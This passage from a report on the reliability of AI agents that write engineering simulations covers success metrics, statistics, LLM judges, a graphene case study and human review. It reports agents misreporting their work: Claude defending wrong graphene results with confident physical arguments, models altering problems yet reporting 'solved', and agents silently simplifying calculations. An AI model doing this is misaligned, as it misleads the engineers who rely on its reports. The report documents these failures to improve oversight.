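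| The solver converges | The OpenFOAM cases of NL2FOAM | The same, because the solver has only solved the equations in the file |
| A language model approves the result | SimBench, for PyChrono | Whatever the judge overlooks |
| One number is close to a reference | FEABench, within 10% | The rest of the solution; the number may also be right by accident |
| Whole fields are close to a reference | FoamBench, for velocity and pressure | Errors below the threshold, or ones that matter only under other conditions |
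| Repeated runs agree statistically with a reference model | Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira's factory models | Quantities that nobody compared, and errors in the reference |

Most benchmarks use the weaker criteria. Of the ten that Shi and Zhang list for engineering simulation, four require only that the simulation run, four add a language model's verdict, and two compare numerical results with a reference. On FoamBench, the choice between a language model's verdict on execution and a strict comparison of the fields changed the success rate by about 20 percentage points in some configurations.

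Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira used the strictest test, which required evidence that the models agreed. The whole 90% confidence interval for the difference had to lie within the margin, so with a margin of 5%, a difference of 3% ± 1% would pass and one of 3% ± 3% would fail. An ordinary significance test would have been unsuitable because, with few runs, it often finds no difference between models that do differ. Even the stricter test detected only 32 of the 45 defects they planted in correct models, presumably because the others had little effect on the quantities they measured.

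### At least one success, or success every time

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, because software usually picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities. Researchers therefore often make several attempts at each task. If c of n attempts succeed, pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts would succeed:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

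C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain only failures. If three of five attempts succeed and k = 2, one of the ten possible pairs contains only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out that the simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ underestimates pass@k on average. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and makes two attempts. Its true pass@2 is 75%. For zero, one or two successes, the simpler formula gives 0%, 75% or 100%, which averages 62.5% when weighted by probability. The correct estimator gives 0%, 100% or 100%, which averages 75%.

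A related measure, written pass^k, estimates the chance that all k attempts succeed, and equals C(c, k) / C(n, k). The two can be far apart. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, three independent attempts give

at least one success: 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%; success every time: 0.9³ = 72.9%.

The first figure is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct attempt. In ordinary programming, tests can often identify it. In simulation, several attempts may run and give different plausible answers. Stürmer and colleagues tested two agents with validation. The better one reached a pass@3 of 1.0 in Modelica, meaning that every function ran in at least one of three attempts, but its simulation fidelity was zero, so there was no correct simulation to choose.

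Retrying after a crash doesn't remove silent errors. Suppose 80% of attempts are correct, 15% run but give wrong results, and 5% crash. An agent that starts again after each crash will almost always produce a simulation that runs, but about 16% of those simulations (15/95) will be wrong, however many retries it is allowed.

These calculations assume the same chance of success on every task, which is rarely true. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing rather than simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 69% of attempts. If it had a 69% chance on every task, it would have solved about 5% of the tasks in all eight attempts and nearly every task at least once. Instead, it solved 44% of them in all eight attempts and never solved 13%, so more than half of the tasks had the same outcome every time.

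Other models are less consistent. In the business tasks of *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 18% in all 20. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success but second by the share of tasks it solved every time. Average success estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so it is the right figure for an engineer who plans to run an agent once and use the result. The share of tasks solved every time matters to someone who needs the agent to handle the same task correctly over repeated runs.

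### What a small sample can show

The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For a share p of successes in n attempts, its 95% limits are

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If every attempt succeeds, the lower limit is simply n/(n + 3.84).

| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 (MOOSEnger on manufactured solutions) | 49% to 94% |
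| 20 of 20 (GEOS with calculated values) | 83.9% to 100% |
| 106 of 110 (Claude Opus 4.6 on FoamBench) | 91.0% to 98.6% |

It takes about 300 consecutive successes to show with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below 1%. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would still succeed 299 times in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05.

The intervals also assume that the attempts are independent samples of the work the agent will do. The 20 GEOS attempts covered only two problems, so they provide little evidence about a third. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. For M tasks with N attempts each, the variance of the average success rate is

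(τ² + v/N) / M,

where τ² is the variance in the chance of success between tasks and v is the average variance of a single attempt at a given task. More attempts reduce only the second term.

If the average success rate is 70% and τ = 0.3, then v = 0.12. One attempt at each of 20 tasks gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Ten attempts at each task reduce it to 7 points, whereas one attempt at each of 200 tasks reduces it to 3. Milletarì and Kundu add that more attempts cannot correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks.

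Repeated runs are still needed to see how much an agent's results vary. Shi and Zhang ran each configuration once, and they treat differences of one or two cases on their small benchmarks as noise. Stürmer and colleagues ran theirs three times, and the standard deviation of the Modelica pass rate reached 0.326 for DeepSeek V3.2. If 13 functions succeeded or failed independently, the standard deviation would be at most about 0.14. Three runs are too few to be sure, but the difference suggests that functions from the same run tend to fail together.

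### Errors that accumulate and repeat

An engineering study usually needs more than one correct simulation. If each model has a 96.4% chance of being correct, the chance that ten independent models are all correct is 0.964¹⁰, or about 69%. The same multiplication applies to the stages of a single study. Park and colleagues divided their lithium diffusion study into five stages. With all its components and longer reasoning, Paimon passed all five in 90 of 100 runs, which corresponds to about 98% per stage. At the same rate, a study with ten stages would succeed 81% of the time.

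In practice, however, errors are often correlated across runs. Repeated runs use the same language model, documentation and request, so whatever causes an error in one run is likely to cause it in the others. In the factory benchmark, all nine attempts at one task doubled a demand that had already doubled.

In *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that simulate processes such as loan applications, then used the programs to answer what-if questions. One question was when a certain case would end if the percentages of cases taking each of two routes changed. Six programs, built separately by two Claude models on the same platform, all returned 47,253 seconds. The correct answer was 207,014. All six could reproduce the historical records exactly, but they didn't apply the new percentages and returned the time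 in those records.

Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose an agent is wrong 10% of the time. If its errors are independent, three runs will all be wrong only 0.1% of the time. If it instead misreads the same 10% of requests in the same way every time, three runs will always agree, and their shared answer will still be wrong 10% of the time. Disagreement is more informative because it shows that at least one answer is wrong or that the request is ambiguous.

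Agreement between different methods is better evidence. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 5.5 work out each answer by reading the rules and records, without a program. Programs written by Claude models gave 277 wrong answers (4.4%). Keeping only the answers that matched Haiku's reduced this to 33 (0.7% of those kept), but also discarded nearly a quarter of the correct answers.

### Language models as judges of simulation code

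Users often have no other way to check the code, so they may ask another language model to judge it. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of such judges in software engineering, calls this approach promising but fragile, because the verdicts depend on the choice of model, the form of the task and the wording of the prompt.

A judge's value depends on how far it lowers the share of wrong models among those it accepts. If a share w of the models is wrong, and the judge rejects a share d of the wrong ones and f of the correct ones, the share after judging is

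w′ = w(1 − d) / [ w(1 − d) + (1 − w)(1 − f) ].

Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) give figures for d and f in *Solver to System*. They paired each of 32 Python solvers for physical equations with a matching formula, description and set of computed values, then asked eight open-weight models whether the four agreed. The models reported a disagreement 63% of the time when the code contained a planted error, but also 47% of the time when everything matched. If 10% of the solvers were wrong, a judge with these rates would reject nearly half of all solvers, and 7% of those it accepted would still be wrong.

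Newer language models are much better judges. With extended reasoning, Gemini 3.7 Flash correctly judged from the code alone whether a solver was physically valid 93% of the time. Running the code added about 2 percentage points. With d = 0.93 and f = 0.07, the share of wrong simulation models would fall from 10% to 0.8%. But the test used textbook solvers, and the defects were errors such as reversed signs, which often made the solution grow without limit. A conductivity of 1 instead of 2 causes no such symptom, and a judge can't detect it without knowing what the user requested.

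A model can also correctly reject a solver for the wrong reasons. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash, even with extended reasoning, missed every defect in 31% of the invalid solvers it rejected. A repair based on those reasons would probably change the wrong line.

Abdul-Muumin and colleagues let a Claude Haiku judge run the program, but it did so in only 42% of cases. They compared it with their own checker, Vouch, which tests whether a program responds properly to the kind of change in the question. For example, Vouch adds an hour to another applicant's work and checks that the results change from that point on but not before. Vouch released answers to 80% of the questions, and 5 of those answers (0.1%) were wrong. It also rejected 7% of the correct answers. When three kinds of Haiku judge accepted as many answers as Vouch, 1.1% to 3.5% of those answers were wrong.

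The comparison somewhat favours Vouch, because nearly all of Vouch's benefit came from one of the three platforms and the researchers had written a separate test for each kind of change. A judge based on the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted no wrong answers, but there were at most four in its sample.

Language models judge code best when the questions are narrow. Park and colleagues had one check scripts against a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the time step was 1 femtosecond. Its verdicts matched human experts' on all 50 scripts in one test and all 84 in another. But the experts had already decided what a correct script must contain, which is often the hardest part of the review.

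### From benchmark tasks to real requests

Many benchmark tasks, including those of FoamBench, FEABench and the first MetaOpenFOAM benchmark, come from public tutorials, so the solutions may be in a language model's training text. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.9% on FoamBench without tutorials in its context, but even that score may come partly from memorized solutions, and outsiders can't inspect the training text to check.

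Benchmark designers can also unintentionally fit a system to its test tasks. To guard against this, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira set aside four of their 18 tasks and didn't use them while designing SimuLean's commands. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 92% of attempts on the other 14 tasks but only 67% on these four. Six of the eight failures on these four came from the task with the ambiguous statement about doubled demand, so overfitting is probably not the main reason for the gap. On the other three, the agent succeeded in 16 of 18 attempts.

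One unclear sentence thus had more effect than the unfamiliarity of the tasks, so benchmarks with unusually clear requests may miss an important source of failure. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues generated their questions from fixed templates, and all 277 wrong answers came from questions that the system had interpreted correctly. Their results measure faults in the programs well but provide almost no information about misreadings, which are likely to be more common with real requests. Shi and Zhang note the opposite problem in other benchmarks, which typically describe a task in one line and leave out the consultation and revision that engineers go through.

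A success rate also applies only to the version of the language model that was tested. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* used dated versions of GPT-5.4, but the names of the GPT-6 models have no date. The provider could change the model behind an undated name, so a later test might measure a different system.

The simulated system can change too. When Abdul-Muumin and colleagues added one worker to a team in the written rules but reused programs built for the old rules, 47% of the answers the programs gave were wrong.

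### The share of accepted models that are wrong

The most useful figure for someone relying on an agent is the share of models delivered as finished that are wrong. An agent that solves 80% of requests and visibly fails on the rest is safer than one that solves 90% and returns a plausible but wrong model for the other 10%. Few studies report this share directly, but several publish enough data to calculate it.

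| Models | Accepted because | Accepted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOOSE files by Claude Sonnet 4.6, one attempt | MOOSE ran them | 145 | At least 59 (41%) |
| MOOSE files by GPT-6 Sol, one attempt | MOOSE ran them | 143 | At least 97 (68%) |
| Lithium studies by a single GPT-5 agent | The result was plausible | 29 | 12 (41%) |
| Lithium studies by Paimon | The result was plausible | 30 | 4 (13%) |
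| Factory models by Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | They built and ran | 237 | 30 (13%) |

The rows come from very different tasks and aren't a ranking, but they show how a better check could be judged. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira wrote eight checks of a factory model's behaviour, such as that no operator is busy while the station is stopped. The checks flagged 16 of the 30 wrong models and 21 of the 207 correct ones. Discarding the flagged models would lower the share of wrong models from 13% to 7%. The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because the researchers already knew the typical errors when they wrote the checks.

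Shi and Zhang recommend that benchmarks report execution, success by the benchmark's own criterion and physical validity separately. For a reader to judge reliability, a report should also contain:

- the numbers of correct results, visible failures and silent errors, from which the share of accepted models that are wrong follows
- the number of tasks, the attempts at each and the results for each task, so that repeated errors are visible
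- the exact versions of the language model, simulator and harness, the repair budget and the material in the context
- the public example closest to each task, and whether the agent could read it
- the success criterion, whether the researchers fixed it before the test, and any errors they found in the reference models

If researchers also publish the generated files, others can apply a stricter criterion later without repeating the runs.

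## Human review and when it can be omitted

A human reviewer can lower the share of accepted models that are wrong if they notice errors that the automatic checks miss. *MarkovSim* (2026) suggests what those errors are. Its agent built engineering simulations in 18 runs and stopped at 134 checkpoints for a proxy engineer to approve or correct the work. The engineer approved it 107 times and corrected it 27 times. All 27 corrections concerned the engineering intent, such as the direction of a load or the geometry that a figure implied, rather than the software. One problem needed no corrections in three rounds, while another needed three or four in every round.

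Experts make mistakes of this kind too. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), someone with eight years' experience of PHREEQC, a simulator of chemical reactions in water, used it to answer 75 questions. The errors came from setting up the simulations, not from reading their output. This result comes from only one person, but it fits the idea that reviewers should spend most of their time on the set-up.

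### The graphene case

*False Summit and Silent Drift* documents what can happen when the user isn't an expert. The task was to simulate how graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, grows on copper foil in a tube furnace. Methane flows through the tube at low pressure and leaves carbon on the hot copper. The gas enters at 300 K and reaches 1,273 K, so its density falls about fourfold. The simulated temperature, flow and chemistry must all be consistent with one another.

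The lead researcher had a background in electrical engineering and knew some Python and C, but had taken no courses in heat transfer or fluid mechanics and had never used MOOSE. In April and May 2026, the researcher worked with two general coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 (later GPT-5.5) and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. Neither agent ever produced a file that converged when asked for the whole simulation in a single prompt. The researcher then built the simulation in six stages, setting a criterion for each in advance.

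| Stage | What it adds | Criterion for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature | 300 K at both ends of the tube, 1,273 K in the heated zone |
| 2 | Methane transport | No loss of methane while the surface reaction is off |
| 3 | Gas flow | Speed at the centre is twice the inlet speed, within 1% |
| 4 | Heat and flow together | The gas speeds up in line with its fall in density |
| 5 | Transport in an expanding gas | Mass balances within 1%; still no methane loss without the reaction |
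| 6 | Surface reaction | Graphene covers between 0 and 100% of the copper; methane balances within 0.3% |

Both agents eventually got through the stages, but some serious errors caused no solver failure. The study calls a wrong value that passes unnoticed from stage to stage "silent drift". In stage 3, GPT set the inlet speed to 14.6 m/s. The correct value follows from the gas supply Q, measured at standard pressure p₀ and temperature T₀, and the tube's cross-section A:

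v = (Q/A) × (p₀/p) × (T/T₀).

With 100.5 cm³ per minute, a 2.54 cm tube, 106.6 Pa and 300 K, this gives 3.45 m/s. Putting in the furnace temperature instead of the inlet temperature gives 14.6 m/s, which is probably how the error arose. The criterion for stage 3 compared the speed at the centre with the speed at the inlet, so any inlet speed would have passed. The error survived 13 prompts. (The criterion itself looks doubtful. A factor of 2 is right for a round tube, but the simulation used a flat cross-section, for which it would be 1.5.)

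A "false summit" is a simulation that converges and looks plausible but has the wrong physics. Both agents at first left the gas density ρ out of the term that describes how the flow carries methane. If u is the gas velocity and Y the methane share, the correct term is ∇·(ρuY), the net amount of methane leaving each small volume. In a steady flow with the same Y everywhere, this is zero, because as much gas leaves as enters. Without ρ the term becomes

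∇·(uY) = Y ∇·u,

which is positive wherever the gas expands. The solver therefore removed methane that no reaction had consumed. In one variant, the methane share fell by 73%, in a pattern that looked like real surface chemistry. Switching off the reaction exposes the error, since the methane should then stay uniform.

Claude produced the most worrying example in stage 6. Its first version of the surface reaction left out the factor that slows growth as the copper fills up. The second had a wrong unit and a fixed methane value, and the third used an inverted formula for density. Each time, Claude explained the result as normal for a reaction that is slow compared with the movement of the gas. When the researcher questioned the third version, Claude gave a more detailed explanation but reached the same conclusion. A person eventually found the errors by checking the equations term by term.

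A short calculation would have raised the alarm. Dividing the amount of carbon in a full layer by the rate at which it arrives gives the approximate time to cover the copper:

τ = (6.3 × 10⁻⁵ mol/m²) / (7.13 × 10⁻⁸ mol/m² per second) ≈ 880 s.

Claude's third version of the simulation covered 98.5% of the copper in half a second. The study reports a discrepancy of a factor of about 200, but these values from its own tables imply a much larger one. The solver had nevertheless converged, the mass balance was nearly perfect, and the coverage was within its permitted range.

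The researcher sorted the failures into eight categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Geometry | GPT left the copper foil out of the flow simulation |
| Missing physics | Claude left out the hydrogen reaction that removes graphene |
| Wrong MOOSE object | The chosen transport object had no parameter for density |
| Wrong form of an equation | Both agents used the transport term without density |
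| Units and parameters | Claude entered carbon's molar mass as 12 kg/mol instead of 0.012 |
| Numerical stability | The computed coverage rose above 100% |
| Connections between parts | The coverage depended on the methane at the inlet, not at the copper |
| Confident misvalidation | An agent defended a wrong result with physical arguments |

Confident misvalidation occurred with both agents. The study considers it the only category that better prompting can't resolve.

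### What the literature directives achieved

The researcher built the simulation with each agent twice, once with only the geometry and process data and once with four instructions drawn from the literature. One instruction required methane transport to use ∇·(ρuY). Phrasing the instructions as requirements worked better than giving the same facts as background.

| | GPT, without | GPT, with | Claude, without | Claude, with |
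|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, stages 1–5 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Prompts, stage 6 | 23 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Conversation turns, all stages | 103 | about 24 | 35 | about 40–45 |

With the instructions, the number of prompts in stage 6 fell by 91% for GPT and 64% for Claude. These figures probably overstate the benefit. The instruction about ∇·(ρuY) states the answer to one of the hardest problems, so a newcomer would have to know in advance which facts matter. The same researcher worked with and without the instructions, so experience may account for some of the drop. With Claude, the total number of conversation turns rose because checking took longer. The study also states that the instructions prevented all errors of geometry, missing physics and equation form where the researcher used them. But its own list of errors includes a density missing from Claude's diffusion term in stage 5 and the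 missing growth factor in stage 6, both of which occurred with the instructions.

This is one person's experience with one problem, and that person also classified the failures. The GPT version changed partway through. The final simulations conserve mass, but nobody has calibrated them against measured growth rates, and the researcher had to raise one of GPT's reaction constants 53-fold to make any growth visible. The case shows that such errors occur and can last a long time, but not how often they do.

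### How many errors an expert finds

A more experienced reviewer would surely have caught some of these errors, but experts also miss many. In the clearest experiment, which predates language models, Savoie and Frey (2012) asked 54 engineers, with a median of 12 years' experience, to adjust a simulated catapult until its ball landed near a target. The researchers had swapped the masses of the aluminium and magnesium arms in the simulation. They didn't mention the mistake, and told the engineers to treat the simulation as if a colleague had sent it. The paper is titled *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models*.

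The catapult had seven settings. Half the engineers changed one setting at a time and kept each change that helped. The other half followed a standard statistical plan in which any two runs differed in four settings. Afterwards, 14 of the 27 engineers who had changed one setting at a time identified the faulty part, compared with 1 of the 27 who had used the statistical plan. Savoie and Frey attribute this to prediction: an engineer can predict the effect of one change and be surprised by the result, but can hardly predict the effect of four changes at once. Knowledge of the physics also helped, but much less than the method did.

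So even under the better conditions, about half of these engineers missed a mistake in one of the three most influential settings. A reviewer who is looking for mistakes might do better. But Savoie and Frey made everyone predict each result before seeing it, to prevent complacency, which few people do in ordinary work. The experiment covers one mistake in one simulation, so the 50% is a rough guide at best.

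### Over-reliance

Most people check generated code less carefully than this. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 accounts from a 2025 survey in which researchers described a task they had done with AI. About 53% mentioned running the code, 3% automated tests and 2% review by another person. Some will have done checks they didn't write down. Respondents who were confident in their evaluation did not reliably report different checks from those who weren't, so a colleague's confidence is a poor sign that the code is correct.

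*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people on AI-assisted software development. A quarter of them thoroughly read every generated line before running it. All but one respondent had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read the code more carefully reported this less often.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated output and discount contrary evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. It may be weaker among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four, and the evidence was much weaker where specialists did tasks from their own work. A reactor engineer reviewing a reactor simulation may therefore be less prone to it than someone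 who uses an agent because the subject is new to them.

The problem also predates language models. NASA reports that its structural experts are alarmed by early-career engineers who accept finite-element results without enough background in mechanics. One comment that troubled them cited the fact that the analysis "ran to completion without any errors" as evidence of quality.

Telling reviewers that a language model wrote the code doesn't solve this. In the eye-tracking experiment in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), software engineers looked longer at code labeled as written by a language model, but they didn't review it more thoroughly.

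A second language model can find errors that people overlook. The AI reviewers in *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) found a disease model that counted recoveries where it needed new infections, and other code that ran but computed the wrong quantity. The human reviewers had not raised these problems. Adding more models of the same kind helps less than their number suggests, because they make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine model judges that was worth about two independent votes.

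### Reviewing a simulation step by step

Before opening the input file for the heated rod, a reviewer could use the original request to list what the simulation should contain: a length of 1, a conductivity of 2, a heat source of 8, both ends at zero and no change with time. The agent's own summary is a poor source for this list because it may repeat the agent's misreading of the request. For larger systems, the agent can prepare the list and an expert can correct it. *AutoSAM* (Abulawi, Ndum and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for SAM, a simulator of whole reactor systems. The agent collects values from reports, drawings and spreadsheets in a readable file for an engineer to check before it writes the SAM input. It extracted about 88% of the information in PDF text, so the engineer has to look for missing values as well as wrong ones.

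The next step is to compare the list with the input file. It is safer to take each item on the list and find the line that implements it than to read the file from top to bottom, because a reader may not notice a missing line. A faulty file may, for example, have no line that sets the temperature at the right end of the rod. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and the seven that none caught were all omissions. People may have the same weakness. The reviewer should also follow each number to the object that uses it, since MOOSE's plain `Diffusion` object ignores the conductivity.

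Hand calculations and limiting cases come next. The rod's peak should be q/(8k) = 0.5. Without the heat source, the temperature should be zero everywhere. Savoie and Frey's result suggests changing one input at a time and predicting the effect first:

| Change | Correct file | File with plain `Diffusion` |
|---|---|---|
| None | Peak 0.5 | Peak 1.0 |
| Conductivity doubled | Peak 0.25 | Peak 1.0 |
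| Heat source doubled | Peak 1.0 | Peak 2.0 |

A reviewer can detect the fault from the middle row without knowing the exact solution, because a better conductor should lower the peak. But that row wouldn't reveal an incorrect conductivity of 1 entered in the right place, since doubling it would also halve the peak. The reviewer needs to check at least one absolute value, and the graphene study's third stage lacked such a check.

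A complicated simulation needs these checks at every stage, because an error is easiest to find just after it is introduced. For generated input files, WarpX's documentation similarly recommends starting from a minimal working example, adding complexity step by step, and doing a short test run before a large one. Deciding beforehand what counts as an acceptable result prevents the agent, or a tired user, from rationalizing an odd one.

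### Records of assumptions

The reviewer also has to know which values the agent chose itself. A harness can require a record like this one, for a rod whose ends are at room temperature:

```
quantity          value       source                     status
heat source       8           request                    given
conductivity      2           request                    given
end temperature   293.15 K    "room temperature"         assumed
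mesh              20 cells    chosen by the agent        assumed
```

The record lets an engineer check the two assumed values in seconds instead of searching for them among the hundreds of lines in a real input file. AutoSAM labels its assumed values this way.

A study that others will rely on needs a fuller record. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, recommend keeping the original text behind each assumption, the units and operating conditions, the exact files and solver settings, and the name of whoever approved each decision. They also recommend keeping the failed runs, since reporting only the successful ones makes the agent look more reliable than it is. *Audit-Grade Harness for Agent-driven Scientific Computation Workflows* adds a log of every action, partly to catch an agent that replaces a difficult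 calculation with a simpler one without saying so.

Such records make a result traceable, but they can all contain the same error. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested a program that traces each number in a report to its source. It flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or run log, but none of the 25 that matched both files and were wrong. A language-model auditor flagged 23 of those 25. The auditor was less dependable on scientific code, where it flagged 62% of the defective programs and 20% of the correct ones in a single reading. Dong's software also issues a receipt that identifies the exact files, the auditing rules and the findings, so a later reader can confirm which version passed.

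### When the agent should stop and ask

Some checks will remain unresolved. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes checkpoints, where a person always reviews the work, from escalation, where the agent decides to stop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule for escalation:

ask a person if p < p_min, or the action is irreversible, or its cost exceeds the budget,

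where p is the estimated chance of success. A harness can enforce the conditions on cost and irreversibility. The estimate of p is much harder, because an agent that has made a silent error usually thinks it has succeeded.

An agent that notices a problem may still not report it in the status that the harness checks. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave models 30 mechanics problems in which one value or assumption made the situation impossible. Three recent models failed to reject the problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of the 12, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still gave the status "solved". Five of these replies mentioned the correction only in the running text. A harness should therefore compare the inputs the agent used with those in the request, and escalate any change regardless of the reported status.

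An agent that knows about a limitation may still not know whether it matters. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on choosing between four designs for computer systems, using a simulator with a deliberate flaw. The flaw changed which design appeared best in half the problems, so always following the simulator would score 50%. GPT-6 Sol scored 66% and Grok 4.7 scored 67%, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored nearly as well as they did with an unflawed simulator. Asking the models to review their choices helped the strongest ones but led several others to make new errors.

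Too much escalation defeats its purpose, because someone who receives many false alarms will soon stop reading them. Taverniers and colleagues had set a target in advance that the language-model critic should approve at least 11 of 12 valid GEOS files, but it sent nearly all of them for human review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends naming the person who decides, listing what that person has to establish, and measuring how often reviewers approve work without opening the evidence. It also recommends counting an agent's explanation as evidence only if it makes a check possible. By that standard, none of Claude's arguments about the graphene reaction would have counted.

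### Requirements in regulated fields

Nuclear engineers have long worried about the "user effect", meaning that different people can get different results when they use the same simulator on the same problem. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Good Practices for User Effect Reduction* (1998) is a status report on the subject, and *User effect on code application and qualification needs* (D'Auria and Bousbia Salah, 2004) discusses it for calculations of reactor accidents. Nuclear analysts therefore already expect to scrutinise an input file, whoever wrote it.

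Section 50.46 of the US nuclear regulations covers accidents in which a reactor loses coolant. It treats the assumptions, parameter values and input handling as part of the model, along with the computer program. Appendix B of the same regulations requires someone other than the original designer to check a safety-related design. An engineer who instructs an agent would presumably count as the designer, so a second person would still have to check the result.

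For medical devices, the main standard is V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018. Under this standard, a company states the question that the simulation will help answer, then judges the risk by how much the decision depends on the simulation and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A simulation that replaces a laboratory test of an implant needs much stronger evidence than one that helps choose which implant to test. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on simulation takes a similar approach. It covers models based on physical principles and excludes stand-alone machine-learning models. The guidance seems to cover an input file for a physics simulator even if a language model wrote the file, because the solver still computes the result from physical equations.

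The North American power-grid reliability standard MOD-033 requires planners to compare their system models with the grid's actual behaviour at least every 24 months. This is a stronger test than reading the input, but it can't validate a simulation of an unbuilt grid. Meng and colleagues, who work at a Chinese grid company's research institute, propose that experts keep authority over critical assumptions, safety limits and final conclusions. They give the example of an agent that correctly computes steady-state voltages and power flows, then wrongly presents them as evidence that the grid would recover from a fault.

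These rules date from before agents could write input files at all reliably, and they don't mention generated files, either to forbid them or to make allowances for them. A company would have to justify the model in the usual way, and the records described above would be the natural evidence.

### The case for unattended use

Reviewing everything has drawbacks. In the MarkovSim runs, four out of five reviews ended in approval, and an engineer who approves hundreds of similar files will probably read the later ones less carefully. Human work is also an imperfect standard, since MooseBench's expert files contained reversed signs.

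Many simulations take little compute and are easy to repeat. Someone comparing 500 shapes for a heat sink may need only a rough ranking and will simulate the best few again before building anything. An error that shifts every result by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. The case for omitting human review is stronger when the agent fills in a few fields of a validated template, because an expert has already checked the equations. It is strongest for a narrow class of requests with an independent check on each result, such as a known solution or rules like those that made all 20 GEOS simulations acceptable.

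Human review should not be omitted when a wrong result could affect the estimate of a safety margin. Abulawi and colleagues warn, in their work on SAM, that errors in an input file can make a reactor's margins look larger than they are. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses SAM in its licensing work, so such an error could affect a decision about a real plant, and rerunning the simulation would not undo that decision.

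### When to review a sample or none

A simple calculation shows how these considerations combine. Let w be the share of simulations that pass the automatic checks but are wrong, d the chance that a reviewer catches such an error, L the loss from using a wrong result and R the cost of a review. Reviewing a simulation is worthwhile if

w × d × L > R.

If 5% of simulations are wrong, reviewers catch half of the errors and a review costs $200, then review pays for itself when a wrong result would cost more than $8,000. If a template and an independent check reduce the error rate to 0.5%, the threshold rises to $80,000. When a wrong result could lead to an injury or a reactor accident, the loss is so large that review is justified at almost any error rate.

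However, w is usually unknown for a new kind of request and can't be estimated from benchmarks on other tasks, so the team has to review every simulation at first and count the errors. This takes longer if reviewers miss some errors. Finding no errors in 300 simulations in a row puts the error rate below 1% if reviewers catch every error, but only below 2% if they catch half.

After that, the team can review a random sample. If it reviews a share s of the simulations, each wrong one has a chance of s × d of being caught, so the expected number of wrong simulations up to and including the first one caught is

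1/(s × d).

With one review in ten and d = 0.5, this comes to 20. The number doesn't depend on the error rate, because rarer errors take longer to accumulate. Sampling therefore makes sense only if the team could tolerate about 20 wrong results, or could find and withdraw them later, which requires good records. If 20 is too many, the team has to review more of the simulations or improve the checks.

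| Use of the simulation | Sensible level of review |
|---|---|
| Supports a safety limit or a decision that nobody can reverse | Every simulation, by someone who didn't instruct the agent |
| New kind of request, or a new version of the language model, simulator or harness | Every simulation, until the team has measured the error rate again |
| Familiar kind of request, with independent checks and results that the team can withdraw | A random sample, and every unresolved check |
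| Exploration, with a reviewed simulation before any decision | Automatic checks only |

If the team explores designs without review and then reviews only the winning one, it will not notice an error that eliminated a better design early on. The team can check for such errors with little effort by simulating a few of the rejected designs again and having a person check the set-up.
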